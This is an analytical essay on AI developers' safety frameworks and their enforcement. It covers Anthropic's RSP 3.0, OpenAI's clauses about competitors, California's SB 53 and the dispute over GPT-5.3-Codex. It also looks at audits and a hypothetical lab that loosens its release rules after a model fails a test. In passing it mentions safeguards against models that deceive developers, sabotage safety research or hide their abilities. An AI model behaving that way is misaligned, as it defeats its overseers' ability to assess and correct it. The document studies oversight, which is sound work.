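Anthropic's change was more open than Alder's. It published the new text with its reasons, left the safeguards already in use in place, and acted before reaching the levels that would have required a pause. But one part is closer to what Alder did on Wednesday. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 drops this threshold and keeps only a higher one, for a model that could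 fit two years of AI progress into one. It recommends that the industry make "a strong argument" for safety at that point, but doesn't commit Anthropic to making the written case itself.

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the update but later warmed to it, mainly because of the Risk Reports and Roadmap. They think it is better to be honest about a promise Anthropic would not have kept. That is fair, but governments and rivals would have had to take notice if Anthropic had stopped work, whereas few people will react to an unwelcome paragraph in a long document. Williams and Freund suggest promises that Anthropic could easily have made, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for any model above a certain capability level. They also note that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even the commitments that remain.

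### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI also reserves the right to weaken its safeguards after a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. It must meet the four conditions described earlier, including staying more protective than the rival.

Suppose three developers block 99%, 95% and 80% of dangerous requests, and all of them adopt this clause. The first two could each lower their rate to just above 80%. The first would then let through almost 20% of dangerous requests instead of 1%. The third couldn't use the clause, because neither of the others is less protective, so the decline would stop with all three blocking about 80%.

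Another of OpenAI's conditions should prevent this, because it rules out a meaningful increase in overall risk. To meet it, the company would have to argue that criminals can already get the same help from the careless rival. That might be true if the rival's model is equally capable and just as easy to obtain. But if the rival's model is somewhat worse at planning an attack, weakening the safeguards on OpenAI's model adds to the danger.

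Under its old policy, Anthropic started with strict future safeguards and could relax them if rivals didn't follow. Version 3.0 mostly reverses this by starting with weaker safeguards and adding to them if rivals do the same or if Anthropic has a clear lead. The company also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's more effective safeguards if it has strong evidence of them and the cost is comparable. This could help good practice spread, but a company that wants to avoid the expense can decide that the evidence isn't strong enough.

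Both kinds of clause rely on facts about rivals that outsiders, and often the companies themselves, can't easily check. A company that uses either kind to weaken its safeguards should therefore publish the comparison it relied on and have someone independent check it before the change takes effect.

### What SB 53 adds

California's SB 53 gives these policies legal force. Its strictest requirements apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must follow their published safety frameworks and not make misleading statements about whether they have done so. They must also review the frameworks at least once a year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new version with a justification.

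Alder's change on Wednesday might therefore be legal. The company could release the model on Thursday and publish its reasons almost a month later, and nobody in the state government has the power to reject them. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers must record how and why they changed the framework and give the AI Office the update within five business days, but they don't need the office's consent either.

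Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and they are capped at $1 million per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about 18 hours. The total could be higher if a court counted many violations, but the investigation and bad publicity would probably worry most companies more than the fine.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The law's first public test came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as having High cyber capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing it without safeguards that the company's framework required at that level. Those safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities.

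OpenAI said it had complied, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It read the framework as requiring these safeguards only if a model with High cyber capability could also work independently for long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. OpenAI accepted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified this in the safety report published with the model.

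OpenAI therefore explained what its rule meant in the same document that applied it. The explanation may have been an honest account of what the company had always intended, but an outsider can't easily distinguish that from a change made to fit the result, which is why the Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the original text did not look ambiguous.

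OpenAI also handled two uncertainties differently. It wrote in the safety report that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High cyber capability, but treated it as High anyway. It had no definitive test of long-range autonomy either, but concluded from indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, that the model fell short. The second conclusion may have been correct, but a company that takes precautions in one case should explain why it doesn't in the other.

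The attorney general's office would not confirm whether it was investigating and does not appear to have announced a finding. After the Hugging Face incident in July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly put the same safeguards in place, this time for large-scale internal use.

California has also turned to older kinds of law. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state's November lawsuit calls the company a public nuisance and its safety promises deceptive. The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from practices the state considers risky. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. If the state wins on deception,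 breaking a safety promise could become expensive even where SB 53's penalties are small, and cautious lawyers might then advise companies to promise less.

### Who checks compliance

SB 53 does not assign anyone to check whether a developer is following its framework. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from a group that campaigns for stronger AI rules, objects that enforcement must rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The Codex dispute fits this description. It became public because a small nonprofit compared two documents, and it depended on tests that only OpenAI could run.

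Developers still have some reason to comply, because they can't know which employee will disclose a breach. Breaches that leave traces in public documents are also easier to find. But Alder could skip half of its tests and report the others accurately, and outsiders might not notice.

In November 2026, Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* defended SB 53's general approach, in which companies design their own risk management and the government verifies their claims. It describes the law as a first step that produces evidence for later rules. It recommends that California strengthen the organisations that can test and assess models, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The law's approach suits a field where nobody is sure which safeguards work, but it will produce little evidence if companies choose what to disclose and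 the state can't verify their disclosures.

A week later, the state published proposals that would go much further. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), California would set minimum standards, and outside organisations would test models during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Alder could still change its own rules, as long as they met the state's minimum standards.

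*Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story in Lost Coast Outpost, describes two proposed changes that would help with detection. Companies would have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI before he described Microsoft's test in India.

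Legislators soon acted on these recommendations. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), on December 7 Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would amend SB 53 to add stronger enforcement and evaluators embedded in the companies. An evaluator already inside Alder might have heard about the failed test before Wednesday. But evaluators could grow close to the staff they work beside, so the state would need to rotate them or have someone else review their work.

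OpenAI, which lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, said in August 2026 that the law should go further. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also protect the company's lead by hindering competitors. Stricter rules could be justified and still benefit OpenAI, and the law's revenue threshold at least spares the smallest companies.

### Outside review and audit

Anthropic's policy provides for two outside checks. In one, a third party reviews roughly once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures. This review could show that Anthropic published a Risk Report on time and that the right people approved it, but not that the report's conclusions were sound.

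The second check covers the Risk Report's conclusions. Reviewers see the report with few or no redactions and publish an assessment of Anthropic's reasoning and decisions, including whether the redactions in the public version materially change what it conveys. The reviewers must know AI safety research well and have no major conflicts of interest.

Under version 3.0, Anthropic has to arrange this review only if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. A model is highly capable if it could replace or dramatically speed up large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Anthropic itself judges whether a redaction is significant. In February 2026, it said that none of its models required such a review, though it was already running pilots.

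Karnofsky explains the late requirement by saying that an outside reviewer would have great credibility, and the company couldn't answer an unfair review without revealing secrets. Suitable reviewers are also hard to find, because many people who understand the subject have friends at Anthropic or might receive donations from its staff. These difficulties are real, but they would also apply to a later review, when the stakes would be higher.

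In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a common scale for such work in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Its four "AI Assurance Levels" range from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. They recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The scale would make it harder for a company to use the same word for a week of interviews and a year of close inspection.

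Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that they get more paid work. The state's advisers suggest licensing auditors and perhaps having officials assign them to companies. An auditor chosen by the state would have less to lose from writing a harsh report, but the company could still hinder the audit by answering questions slowly.

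An auditor could also miss Alder's change by checking only whether Thursday's approval followed the rule in force that day. To catch it, the auditor needs every version of the rules, with dates, and the test results available at the time of each change.

### The record so far

Companies have missed simpler commitments than these. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August. In each case, people began using the model without being able to read the developer's safety evidence.

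The companies may still have run the tests. Google described its first release as experimental, and OpenAI's explanation might be reasonable for a model that adds little to an earlier one. But developers decide for themselves whether to call a model "experimental" or "frontier". Since January 2026, SB 53 has required a transparency report by the time a new frontier model is deployed, so a similar delay might now break the law.

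Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. The scores are based on public information, so they measure how far outsiders could confirm that companies kept their commitments. They understate compliance if some companies kept their security promises without describing how.

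A company can also leave an outdated rule in place, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-6 Astra without first publishing a revised framework.

### Treating a rule change as a checkpoint

A developer can reduce these problems by reviewing changes to its rules as carefully as changes to its models. Alder could tighten a criterion at once, since tightening can't help a model that has just failed. To loosen one, it would have to publish both versions and its reasons, get the board's approval, and wait 30 days. The looser criterion would not apply to any model that Alder had already begun to test.

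Under this rule, Alder cannot release the model that failed on the ninth day until it improves the filter or grants a recorded exception to the two-week test. An exception is better than an amendment here because it leaves the failure visible. The head of safety would have to write that the model failed and that she is releasing it anyway, which is harder than writing that it passed.

Some criteria will turn out to be badly designed and could delay a harmless model or a useful security fix. The exception covers urgent cases, so these delays should do little harm as long as exceptions are rare. If Alder grants one for every release, its written criteria no longer describe how it decides.

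The board could still abolish the waiting period itself, as Anthropic removed its commitment to pause. To prevent this, Alder could write the waiting period into its contracts with large customers, or a state could require it by law. SB 53 already requires developers to publish material changes within 30 days of making them. If the law required publication 30 days before a weaker rule took effect, Alder would have to explain Wednesday's change while the model was still unreleased.
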